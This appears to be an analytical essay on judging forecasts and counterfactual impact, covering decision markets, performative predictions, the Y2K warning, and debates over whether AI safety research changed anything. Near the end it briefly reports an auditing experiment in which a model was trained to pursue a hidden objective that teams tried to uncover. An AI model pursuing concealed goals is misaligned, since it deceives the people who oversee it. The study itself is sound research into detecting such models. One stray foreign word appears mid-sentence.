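
Suppose the decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The chances cancel out, so the expert can't improve her score by influencing the decision.

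| Expert's report | Favoured action | Expected penalty, ordinary scoring and no randomness | Expected penalty, random choice and weighted scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 60%, B 5% | A | 0.24 | 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875 |
| False: A 4%, B 5% | B | 0.0475 | 0.5536 + 0.0475 = 0.6011 |

The lie now more than doubles her penalty, because in the rare cases when the decision-maker takes A, her false forecast for it counts ten times. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions that are unlikely to be marked, unless those questions carry proportionally more weight.

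The weighting of the score matters as much as the randomness. Chen and Kash give an example of a market with random choice but a different score. The current forecasts for two actions are 80% and 70%. A trader who believes both does best by changing each to 75%, which destroys the information about which action is better.

However, taking B one time in ten to keep forecasts honest lowers the overall chance of success from 60% to 54.5%. Taking B only one time in a hundred would reduce this loss but make the scores very erratic. A 5% forecast for B would then earn a penalty of 0.25 if B failed and about 90 if it succeeded. And no responsible company would release a dangerous model without safeguards one time in ten to get honest forecasts from its advisers.

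*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts to forecast a proxy and then choosing the action that looks best. This helps if the decision-maker will see the proxy whatever they decide. For example, a company could ask for forecasts of how a model will do on a weapons test, which it can run whether or not it releases the model. The company would still need other evidence that the test result predicts real harm.

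### What can stand in for the missing branch

AI companies adopted safety policies for reasons, not at random, and those reasons may also have affected how safe the companies were. The grader doesn't know the probability that a company would have chosen differently, and it may have been zero, so the grader can't use methods that divide by it. Several other kinds of evidence can provide a partial answer.

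The best evidence of what would have happened without the safeguards is limited and comes from a small experiment. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether its Claude 3 models helped people answer harmful biological questions, compared with people who had only internet search. According to the results Karnofsky quotes, people with an unprotected version were slightly more accurate and took less time than those using search, while people with the protected version did no better than those using search. Because the experiment measured only answers to questions, it can't show how many people would have sought such help or whether any of them would have gone on to build a weapon.

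A grader can also compare companies or countries that made different choices, but the more careful ones tend to adopt more safeguards. In the earlier example, careful companies had a 2% chance of a serious accident and careless ones 20%. If only the careful companies adopt a commitment that does nothing, their expected accident rate will still be a tenth of the careless companies' rate. It would be fairer to compare models that barely reached a threshold with models that barely missed it, but there are very few of these. Small samples are a problem in general. Even eight careless companies, each with an independent 20% chance of an accident, have a 17% chance of getting through without one.

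Other fields offer more cases. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials, so the record of laboratory accidents might help show whether rules of this kind work. But the company warned that its own rules would need to change rapidly, unlike the relatively stable biosafety system. A laboratory also usually knows which organism it is handling, while an AI developer has to discover what its model can do. Analogies are most useful for finding ways a rule might fail. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would fail, especially if the grader picked them after seeing the result.

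Expert panels can estimate what would have happened if events or decisions had gone differently. A grader might ask ten biosecurity specialists, working separately, how likely an attack would have been without the safeguards. This measures how much they agree, but not whether they are right. The grader can mix in questions about comparable cases whose results are known but obscure, and give more weight to the specialists who do well on those. The specialists may still share a mistaken picture of how terrorists behave, and hindsight also biases their judgments of well-known events.

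Forecasts recorded beforehand avoid hindsight bias, and the outcome of the branch taken will at least show which forecasters predicted that branch well. There is some evidence, though thin so far, that markets can predict the results of an action before anyone takes it. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets that its writer opened on planned randomised self-experiments. The writer ran two of the experiments, on vitamin D₃ and the Pomodoro method of timed work, and points out that two results are very little to go on.

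### What a conditional price leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, argues that conditional markets have "all the same problems as observational studies" unless people are careful. A price estimates how likely the event is given that somebody took the action, but people may take the action because of something they learned.

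Suppose there is a 20% chance that tests will show a new AI model to be dangerous, and that its developer will pause work only in that case. A dangerous model has a 30% chance of causing an accident if the developer carries on and a 10% chance if it pauses. A safe model has a 1% chance either way. The overall risk would therefore be 6.8% if the developer never paused and 2.8% if it always did. But an accurate prediction market that closes before the tests will put the chance of an accident at 10% if the developer pauses and 1% if it doesn't, which makes pausing look ten times as dangerous as carrying on.

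Traders have made this kind of error in a real market. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how a user of the forecasting site Manifold ran a thought experiment proposed by Dynomight. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser reveals which kind B is 24 hours before trading ends, then flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the other market. Before the reveal, traders priced B far above A, although A was slightly more likely to land heads. Their reasoning was sound, because if B turned out to be the tails version, its market would be cancelled and they would get their money back, so they risked almost nothing by paying more than 59 cents.

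Robin Hanson, the economist who invented futarchy, accepts this result in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. He attributes the bias to a sequence in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and only then does somebody decide. Once B's nature was public, the closing prices were no longer misleading. He recommends announcing when the decision will take place and letting people with inside knowledge trade beforehand. If the timing is uncertain, he would run a market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* is harsher, calling the underlying confusion enough to cripple futarchy by itself. Hanson seems right that timing can remove this bias, but a grader who finds an old conditional price can't control when traders set it, and so needs to check whether the decision-makers learned anything important afterwards.

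In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals a futarchy would otherwise adopt. This usually does less harm than randomly adopting bad proposals. He says it should give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates for adopted proposals could still be biased. A reader asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the decision being random. It probably would, unless chance were the only reason for rejecting a proposal at that stage. An AI company could similarly delay one release in twenty at random, which would be far safer than randomly dropping its safeguards.

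Forecasts about an if-then commitment are most useful if people record them after test results trigger it and before the developer decides what to do. In the example of the dangerous model, forecasters who had seen the test results could correctly give 10% if the developer pauses and 30% if it carries on. But if they are sure the developer will keep its promise to pause, they know nobody will ever score the 30%, so they have little reason to think hard about it.

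## How should a warning be scored if it changed what happened?

A *performative prediction* is a prediction that changes the chance of the thing predicted, because people react to it. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases is self-defeating if it persuades a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down and makes the forecast look wrong. A newspaper's prediction of a bank run is self-fulfilling if it leads readers to hurry to withdraw their money.

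### The year-2000 problem

The best-known warning that may have prevented the harm it predicted was about the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. People feared failures in power grids, banks and air traffic control, and organisations spent roughly $300 billion to $500 billion on checks and repairs. Then very little went wrong. In KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), the historian Zachary Loeb said that if you do what a crisis requires, people will often "remember it as being a joke".

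The Y2K warning could also have been partly self-fulfilling. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence. The warning could have caused that loss by frightening customers, even if every computer had worked.

The best evidence that some repairs were necessary comes from tests run before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how Chrysler shut down an assembly plant in 1997 and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the payroll time clocks failed. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those had a fault. That is roughly three controllers, or fewer than one in 200 of all those tested. Kraft would have had to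 stop any process whose controller failed, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked.

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He had said much the same in print before 2000. His main evidence is that those who did little to prepare also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and small businesses and schools that had not prepared reopened in January with few difficulties. He also notes that many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs.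 This is a good argument about critical systems, but less serious failures did occur. In December 1999, for example, faulty card machines delayed thousands of British retailers and their customers.

The comparison with Italy is weaker than it looks. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) reports that when Italy's coordinator began checking with key utilities, they told him the problem had already been fixed. Multinational companies had apparently been working with them without telling the government. Countries that started late could also copy the early starters' methods and repair only the equipment known to be vulnerable. Quiggin replies that copying should not have worked if people really had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and that if it did work, Australia should have copied too. The first objection is strong, but the second is less convincing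 because some countries had to start early for others to have methods to copy.

Small businesses are better evidence for Quiggin's argument. The United States alone had more than 23 million of them, and many were not ready. The official American explanation was that firms fix small problems quickly and don't report them. As Quiggin notes, this implies that most firms could safely wait for something to break and then fix it.

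The warning clearly overstated how many embedded chips, the ones inside machines such as lifts and pumps, would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, two or three thousand times lower. The committee still judged the spending necessary, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. Quiggin thinks the evidence for changing course was sufficient by early 1999 and decisive by the middle of that year. The disagreement is partly about when planners should have changed their minds, and both sides could be right about the money spent in 1998.

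None of these sources is neutral. Martyn Thomas had led Y2K work for the consultancy Deloitte, the committee had spent two years urging people to prepare, and Quiggin was defending his own forecast. Looking back 25 years later in *Y2K*, Quiggin complained that everyone had claimed victory and almost nobody had done a serious evaluation. But he accepts that the repairs succeeded in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. The consultancy IDC took a middle position. It estimated worldwide overspending at about $70 billion, as IT World Canada reports, roughly a fifth of its estimate of total spending. The warning was probably right about some important systems, but badly wrong about how many there were.

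### When the honest forecast scores worst

If people react to a forecast, it is honest only if it is still accurate after they have reacted. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*, and a situation can have several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how a newspaper's forecast of a run on an imaginary bank affects the chance of a run. The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper puts the chance at 10%, enough readers stay calm to make that correct, and if it says 90%, enough of them panic. Both forecasts have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, although the 90% forecast is far worse for the bank. The newspaper would score better still by announcing that a run is certain. By the same formula, the chance of a run would then be about 95% and the expected penalty only about 0.05.

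There may also be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* describes policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. The distancing always works, so any forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, which means no forecast is correct. This happens because the policymakers react suddenly at a threshold. If the true chance changes smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one fixed point.

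*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) sets out two simple models of how people react to a forecast. Here p is the chance of the event before anyone publishes a forecast, and f is the published forecast.

Drift: new chance = αf + (1 − α)p

Reversion: new chance = 0.5w + (1 − w)p, where w = 4(f − 0.5)²

In the drift model, an event's chance moves towards the forecast. For example, a forecast of high inflation can make people buy early, which pushes prices up. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the forecast's influence. In the reversion model, confident forecasts push the chance towards 50%. If a forecaster says a candidate is almost certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home. A candidate with a 70% chance would fall to about 57% after a forecast of 90%, and to 50% after a forecast of certainty.

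Here is a drift example with p = 0.5 and α = 0.6, so that the new chance is 0.2 + 0.6f.

| Published forecast | True chance afterwards | Error | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 points | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 10 points | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 10 points | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 20 points | 0.20 |

The only honest forecast is 50%, and it has the worst expected score in the table. A forecaster who announces certainty is wrong by 20 points, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected penalty. But the announcement also makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the unavoidable part of the penalty from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecast. Scoring pundits this way gives them a reason either to predict disaster with certainty or to dismiss it completely.

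Chan proved that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. In both models, whenever p is anything other than 0, 0.5 or 1, a forecaster can improve the expected score by reporting something slightly different from p. In Chan's simulations, forecasters exaggerate under drift and understate under reversion. Fines for misreporting reduce the problem but never eliminate it. With a Brier score, drift of α = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the best forecast without fines is about 77%. A fine equal to the squared misreport brings it down to 72.5%, and larger fines bring it closer to 70%. But an auditor needs some idea of the true probability to set such fines, and an auditor who knew it would have little need for the forecaster.

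### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

In theory, a scoring rule can reward accurate forecasts of a yes-or-no event even when the forecast changes the event's chance of happening. Oesterheld and colleagues assume a known limit on how much the true chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. They prove that for any such limit, someone can design a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to the true chance that results from it. If the chance always moves by less than the forecast does, there is only one fixed point, meaning a forecast that exactly matches the resulting chance, and the rule can also bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to that point.

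However, such a rule must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one-half. They prove that every rule with the guarantee has this defect, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks. If there are several fixed points, the rule also gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the highest or the lowest, whichever is better for the world.

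The theoretical solution fails when there are three or more outcomes, because no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster has little influence, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence. This matters for AI because interesting questions, such as whether a government will ban a technology, license it or leave it alone, often have more than two possible outcomes.

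In simulations with the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was sizable. For two outcomes and an influence of up to one half, the largest error was half the influence, so a forecaster who moves the true chance by 0.2 percentage points for every percentage point in the forecast may gain by being wrong by up to 10 percentage points. For five outcomes, 948 of 1,000 randomly generated worlds produced results, with an average distance of 0.100 between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities and a median of 0.076. Wrongly shifting about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.1. These are toy worlds, so the results don't show how far real experts would stray.

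Forecasters can reach a fixed point more easily if they don't try to profit from their own influence. In the drift example, someone who publishes 90% finds that the chance has become 74%. If they then publish 74%, the chance falls to about 64%, and further corrections bring both the forecast and the chance to 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that prediction markets settle near fixed points if every trader is small, because no trader can gain much by influencing events. But they note that an honest forecast can still do harm, such as the accurate 90% forecast of the bank run.

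### Forecasting each response

The October 2025 paper on conditional forecasts proposes instead giving a separate probability for each way people might respond. The grader then scores the forecast for the response that occurred. In the paper's Covid-19 example, "many cases without social distancing, few cases with it" is right whatever policymakers do, though no single number can be right. Climate scientists already forecast this way when they project temperatures under several levels of pollution.

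This works only if all of the forecast's influence on the outcome comes through the response. A warning that describes how someone could misuse an AI model might prompt its developer to add safeguards but also give criminals the idea. A forecast that mentions only the safeguards would leave out the effect on criminals. The method also requires that nothing else influence both the response and the outcome.

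Even then, an adviser can sometimes gain by lying about one response to steer people towards another, so the paper defines two senses in which a scoring rule can be proper:

- It is *observationally* proper if forecasters expect their best score when they are right about every response that has some chance of following their forecast.
- It is *counterfactually* proper if forecasters expect their best score when they are right about the responses that have no chance of following it.

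An ordinary Brier score for the response that occurred can fail both tests. The paper proves that if people may react to forecasts in almost any way, no ordinary scoring rule of a very broad kind is even observationally proper. It does find a repair for the observational sense, which is to stop charging forecasters for events that are hard to predict. If n similar cases had the same response, and the event happened in a share s of them, the grader can estimate the squared error of the forecast f as

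(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average, this gives the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. In the drift example, the honest forecast of 50% would have an expected penalty of zero, and the two extreme forecasts would each have an expected penalty of 0.04. However, the method needs at least two cases with each response that occurs, and many AI warnings concern an event that can happen only once.

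For a single warning, the grader can score only the forecast whose condition was met. Suppose a warning gives a 60% chance of a serious AI-enabled attack if companies do nothing and a 10% chance if they add safeguards. They add the safeguards and no attack follows. The 10% forecast gets a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01, and the 60% forecast remains untested because it applied only if companies did nothing. A critic would therefore be wrong to score the warning as a failed 60% forecast, with a penalty of 0.36, and a supporter who says the safeguards averted a 60% chance of disaster is assuming that the untested forecast was correct.

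A sceptic who had put the chance at 10% with or without safeguards would also score 0.01. The two disagree about whether the safeguards were worth having, but the quiet year gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

### Telling a warning that worked from a false alarm

To check the 60%, a grader has to look for places where people did nothing. The ideal case would be two identical systems where only one system's operators heard the warning. Thomas quotes a report of something close to this from the end of 1996, when an aluminium plant shut down and its equipment was damaged because its software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but they heard about the failure in time to override the software by hand. The fault involved a leap year rather than the year 2000, but the case leaves little doubt that the warning worked.

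Usually the comparison is less clean, and a lot depends on whether those who ignored a warning were really unprotected. Imagine ten countries that made no official preparations and had no serious failures. If the danger was real, each unprotected country had a 30% chance of a serious failure, and if it was exaggerated, each had a 1% chance. Treating the countries as independent, ten quiet ones favour "exaggerated" by

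0.99¹⁰ / 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 32 to 1

But if multinationals had quietly made repairs in eight of them, only two were really unprotected and the ratio falls to about 2 to 1, which is why the dispute over Italy is so important.

A lack of reported failures doesn't prove that nothing failed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, even though reliable news services had reported many incidents in those countries. Records of the faults people found during repairs would be better evidence, especially if they show what each fault would have done.

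Scoring a warning's mechanism separately from its scale also helps. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, quotes the programmer Robert Bemer, who wrote in 1979 that dropping the first two digits of the year could make a program fail in 2000. Failures in tests confirm that Bemer was right about the mechanism two decades early, but they don't support the later claims that society would collapse.

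| Evidence | What it showed about 2000 | A counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without protection | Chrysler's plant failed, as did about three of Kraft's 832 controllers | Tests of the same model with and without its safeguards |
| People who ignored the warning | Small firms had few lasting problems | Accident records of developers that release similar models without safeguards |
| Smaller failures beforehand | Card machines failed in 1999, but no critical systems were reported to have | Minor incidents with the same cause as the predicted disaster |
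| Records of what was fixed | Many organisations found faults, but hardly anyone evaluated them | Logs of dangerous requests or actions that safeguards stopped |

### Warnings about AI

For some AI risks, researchers can already collect the evidence in the first row. Anthropic's 2024 test of Claude 3 with and without its protections resembled Chrysler's clock test. The unprotected version helped people slightly, which counts against anyone who said those models were already very dangerous but is little evidence about later ones. Warnings that AI will take over are harder to test early, because researchers can't give a model its future abilities the way engineers could set a clock forward to 2000.

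Loeb draws a different lesson from Y2K. He suggests that dramatic scenarios may distract people from the more ordinary danger of building AI into banking, telecommunications and other services that everyone depends on. A warning about dependence on AI would be easier to score, because an operator can switch off an AI system for a day and see what stops working.

AI warnings may also have been self-fulfilling. Critics sometimes charge that talk of enormously powerful AI encouraged the race people were warning about, by persuading founders, investors and governments that the technology was worth pursuing. Some of the people giving the warnings seem to have worried about this too. For example, the speakers at a 2018 talk on short timelines reportedly kept it confidential.

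If a forecast that companies would race helped cause the race, it deserves less credit for foresight than its score suggests. Whether the warning did harm is a separate question that depends on what else it changed. The calculation below illustrates this with invented chances of disaster.

| | No race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 10% | 40% |
| Safeguards | 5% | 20% |

Suppose that without a warning, there is a 30% chance of a race and companies add no safeguards. If the risk is 10% without a race and 40% with one, the overall risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%. If a warning raises the chance of a race to 50% but also leads companies to add safeguards that halve both risks, the overall risk falls to 12.5%. The warning would do net harm only if it raised the chance of a race above 93%. If the safeguards cut each risk by only a tenth, that threshold falls to 37%, so the same warning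 would do net harm.

So the critics would have to show that the warnings substantially sped up AI development, and the defenders would have to show that the warnings produced safeguards that work. A race followed the warnings, but that doesn't establish the critics' claim, because companies also had commercial reasons to build powerful AI. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't establish the defenders' claim either.

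## How can one tell whether a playbook made any difference?

As with the warnings that may have encouraged an AI race, nobody can see what companies would have done without a playbook. Claims that a playbook changed something also tend to merge three questions:

- Did people follow the advice?
- Did they follow it because of the document?
- Did following it help?

Suppose a company doubles its security budget after a playbook recommends it. If the board had approved the increase a month before the playbook came out, the company did what the playbook advised, but the playbook did not influence the decision. If the playbook did persuade the board, the company may still have spent the money on measures that would not stop a serious attacker.

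Advice that repeats existing plans can look very influential. Imagine a playbook with ten recommendations for a company that already intends to carry out eight of them. The company will adopt 80% of the advice even if nobody there reads it. Another playbook might make ten recommendations the company had not planned to follow, and lead it to adopt two. Its adoption rate is only 20%, but it changed more of what the company did. So a grader needs to know what the company was planning on the day the playbook came out. This is especially important when authors and companies are close. Given Karnofsky's family tie to Anthropic, for example, a match between his advice and the company's policies is poor evidence of who influenced whom.

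### What a clue is worth

Political scientists often investigate single cases by *process tracing*. The investigator writes down each step by which a cause would have produced its effect, then looks for the traces those steps should have left. For a playbook, the steps might be somebody at the company reading it, raising it in a meeting, changing a draft policy and getting the change approved. The traces would be emails, minutes and old drafts.

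In the 1990s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests that such evidence can provide. They differ in how likely the evidence would be if the playbook mattered and if it didn't. The table uses made-up probabilities for a grader who starts 30% confident that a playbook changed a company's policy.

| Test | Example | Chance of finding it if the playbook mattered | Chance if it did not | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
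|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Staff discussed the playbook on the company's internal chat | 60% | 45% | 36% | 24% |
| Hoop | The company had not settled its policy when the playbook came out | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | The policy repeats an unusual mistake from the playbook | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | A full set of drafts shows someone adding the rule and citing the playbook | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |

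An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but passing proves little, since many wrong explanations would pass too. Smoking-gun evidence is very hard to account for unless the playbook had an influence, but few influential playbooks leave any, so its absence hardly matters. Most evidence that people offer for a document's influence, such as the number of readers or a mention in a speech, is straw-in-the-wind evidence, which only weakly supports the explanation when present and only weakly counts against it when absent.

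The last two columns come from Bayes's rule. Suppose the head of the company's policy team tells an interviewer that the playbook prompted the change. The grader thinks there is a 60% chance of hearing this if the playbook mattered and a 10% chance if it didn't, because people are sometimes polite to authors. The statement is therefore six times likelier if the playbook mattered, and the grader's confidence rises from 30% to

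(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

If the interviewer asks and the team's head gives the playbook no credit, the grader's confidence that it made a difference falls to 16%. These results are sensitive to the 10% chance of undeserved credit, which is only a guess. A company that wants to look responsible has a motive to say that it listened to safety advice. If that motive raises the chance of undeserved credit to 30%, a statement crediting the playbook raises the grader's confidence only to 46%.

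The number of places the grader searched also matters. If there are ten possible traces, and each has an independent 10% chance of turning up even if the playbook had no influence, the grader has a 65% chance of finding at least one. Reporting only the traces that turned up can therefore make a playbook with no influence look influential.

### Building a case and testing it against rivals

Around 2000, John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator of public programmes, developed *contribution analysis*, a method for assembling such clues into a case. He thought evaluators could seldom work out what share of a result one programme had caused, so he designed the method to assess whether the programme made a real contribution alongside other causes.

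The evaluator first sets out a theory of how the programme was supposed to work, what it assumed at each step, and what else could have produced the same result. They collect the existing evidence and write the best account it supports. Then they look for the weakest links in that account, gather more evidence about them, and revise the account. Mayne would accept a claim of contribution only if the theory was plausible, people had carried out the programme's activities, the expected steps had followed, and the evaluator had examined the other influences.

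Ruling out other explanations takes the most work. A company that improves its security after reading a playbook might have been responding to a break-in, a demanding customer or a new law. The evaluator has to find evidence that would differ depending on the cause. For instance, a company responding to customers would probably protect their data first, while one following the playbook would start with the files that contain its AI models.

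Evaluators have reached fairly confident verdicts about some advocacy campaigns this way. Michael Quinn Patton described one in 2008, in which foundations spent about $2 million over nine months trying to influence a US Supreme Court decision. The evaluators interviewed people on the campaign and knowledgeable outsiders, studied the ruling, and considered whether the justices would have decided the same way without the campaign. They concluded that it had contributed significantly. The conclusion is reasonable, but they had no access to the justices' private deliberations, where the decisive evidence would be.

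A narrower claim is easier to support. In 2011 Oxfam and several Ghanaian organisations published a report disputing official figures that more than 60% of Ghanaians had active health insurance. The insurance authority later changed its counting method, and its figure fell to 34%. Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce evaluated the campaign by combining process tracing with Bayes's rule, and found strong evidence that it had contributed to the change. But correcting the figure fell far short of the campaigners' goal of free health care for everyone.

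Some specialists doubt that evaluators can reliably tell whether a single campaign made a difference. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in 2011 that political results depend too much on timing and opponents, and that funders should judge advocates' long-run skill instead. This advice is hard to apply in AI safety, where few advocates have a long record.

### Would companies have studied interpretability anyway?

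In 2026, members of the effective altruism movement argued about whether AI safety work had changed anything. One sceptic said that interpretability research, for example, would have happened without the safety field. Companies had a commercial reason to do it, the sceptic argued, because customers don't want a product whose workings nobody understands.

A defender of the field replied with a count of citations to recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, which was far ahead of the other companies. The count is a sensible way to test whether the research was driven by customers or by concern about safety. If customers were driving it, OpenAI should do at least as much as Anthropic, since it has far more users.研究 driven by concern about safety should cluster in companies with many safety-minded staff, as it does. The evidence is still fairly weak,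 because the count came from a quick search and the person who made it expected disagreement about which papers qualified. Safety-minded companies may also have hired people who would have done the same research elsewhere.

The early history is more persuasive. Chris Olah, who more or less founded mechanistic interpretability and coined its name, discussed AI risk at an effective altruism conference in 2015, while he worked at Google. He and his colleagues published influential work on the "circuits" inside neural networks in 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when companies did not yet have a mass market to reassure. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that before this work, machine learning researchers were strongly attached to treating models as black boxes.

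Olah's presence at a conference doesn't show that he did his research because he was worried about AI risk. Letters or funding applications from the time in which he gave that reason would be much better evidence. Notes showing that he would have done the research out of curiosity would support a sceptic. The US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a large programme on explainable AI in 2016 for its own reasons, which also supports the sceptic. But that programme mostly aimed to explain individual decisions to users, not to work out how a whole network operates. The safety field probably brought forward research on whole networks, perhaps by several years, while research on explaining individual decisions would have happened anyway.

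It is much less clear whether the research has made AI safer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. The sceptic objected that a team could find the objective by searching the training documents. Since the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result can't show how much the interpretability tools added. A better experiment would give two groups of teams the same training data and let only one group use the tools.

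### Did alignment researchers mostly make AI more capable?

Ngo makes a harsher argument about the alignment field as a whole. He argues that the field planned to advance alignment faster than *capabilities* (what AI systems can do), but that its researchers instead played a major part in advancing capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

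Much of Ngo's evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano and other researchers worried about AI risk helped develop RLHF at OpenAI as a step towards supervising more capable systems. It also made language models far more pleasant to use. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet, and alignment researchers joined it partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

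Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, pushed OpenAI to build larger language models, arguing in part that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. Geoffrey Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped convince sceptical colleagues that language models mattered and led development of a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said of that work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

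This is good evidence that alignment researchers contributed to the technology behind today's chatbots, but weaker evidence of how much sooner the technology arrived. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo responds by citing OpenAI's finding that its labellers preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. He assumes the larger model had already learned from good examples. If it was the original GPT-3, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of learning from examples, which is what he and Christiano disagree about. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had trained the small model to please the same labellers. Ngo conceded that allowing for this could bring the factor of 100 "a long way down".

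Google's record also supports Christiano. By 2021 it had a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, trained on human-rated conversations without RLHF. But Google didn't release LaMDA widely before ChatGPT came out. Without alignment researchers, the technology might well have arrived at about the same time, but the surge of investment after ChatGPT might not have happened.

Ngo withdrew another piece of evidence when it failed a hoop test. He had written that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve as they grow. Readers replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it.

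### The replies

Some readers explained the lopsided results more simply, by arguing that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI was weak. In that case, even a well-run field might have made more progress on capabilities. Suppose the chance of such a record is 90% if the field chose a bad strategy and 80% if it chose a good one but the problem was very hard. A grader who starts out 50% confident that the strategy was bad should be only 53% confident after seeing the record.

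So there may have been no better route. To show there was one, Ngo would need examples of people who avoided capabilities work and made more progress on alignment. He thinks his own field, the mathematical study of agents, is going very well. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise advanced AI, thinks Ngo is overconfident in his ability to recognise real progress.

Marks accepts that much alignment research has made AI more commercially valuable and sped up its development. He asks for a proper analysis of the benefits, which he thinks the retrospective treats as close to zero. He thinks things could be much worse. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, people can still read a rough account of their reasoning, and the models are somewhat useful for investigating AI misbehaviour. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but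 attributes most of this to luck.

He also says that nobody can reliably evaluate the comparisons Marks wants, and that he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His main complaint is that people should not have great power if their results contradict their goals and they then make excuses. This is a fair complaint about some individual arguments. But he can't avoid the comparison entirely, because saying that people achieved the opposite of what they wanted implies a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

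| Point in dispute | Evidence that would support Ngo | Evidence that would support his critics |
|---|---|---|
| Whether RLHF mattered | New users strongly prefer a model trained with RLHF to one that learned only from good examples | They hardly notice a difference |
| Whether others would have launched a chatbot | Company records from 2021 and 2022 contain no such plans | The records show a launch planned for 2023 |
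| Whether alignment research reduced the danger | Equally capable models trained without its techniques behave just as well | They behave much worse |
| Whether a better route existed | Groups that avoided capabilities work got further on alignment per researcher | They got no further |

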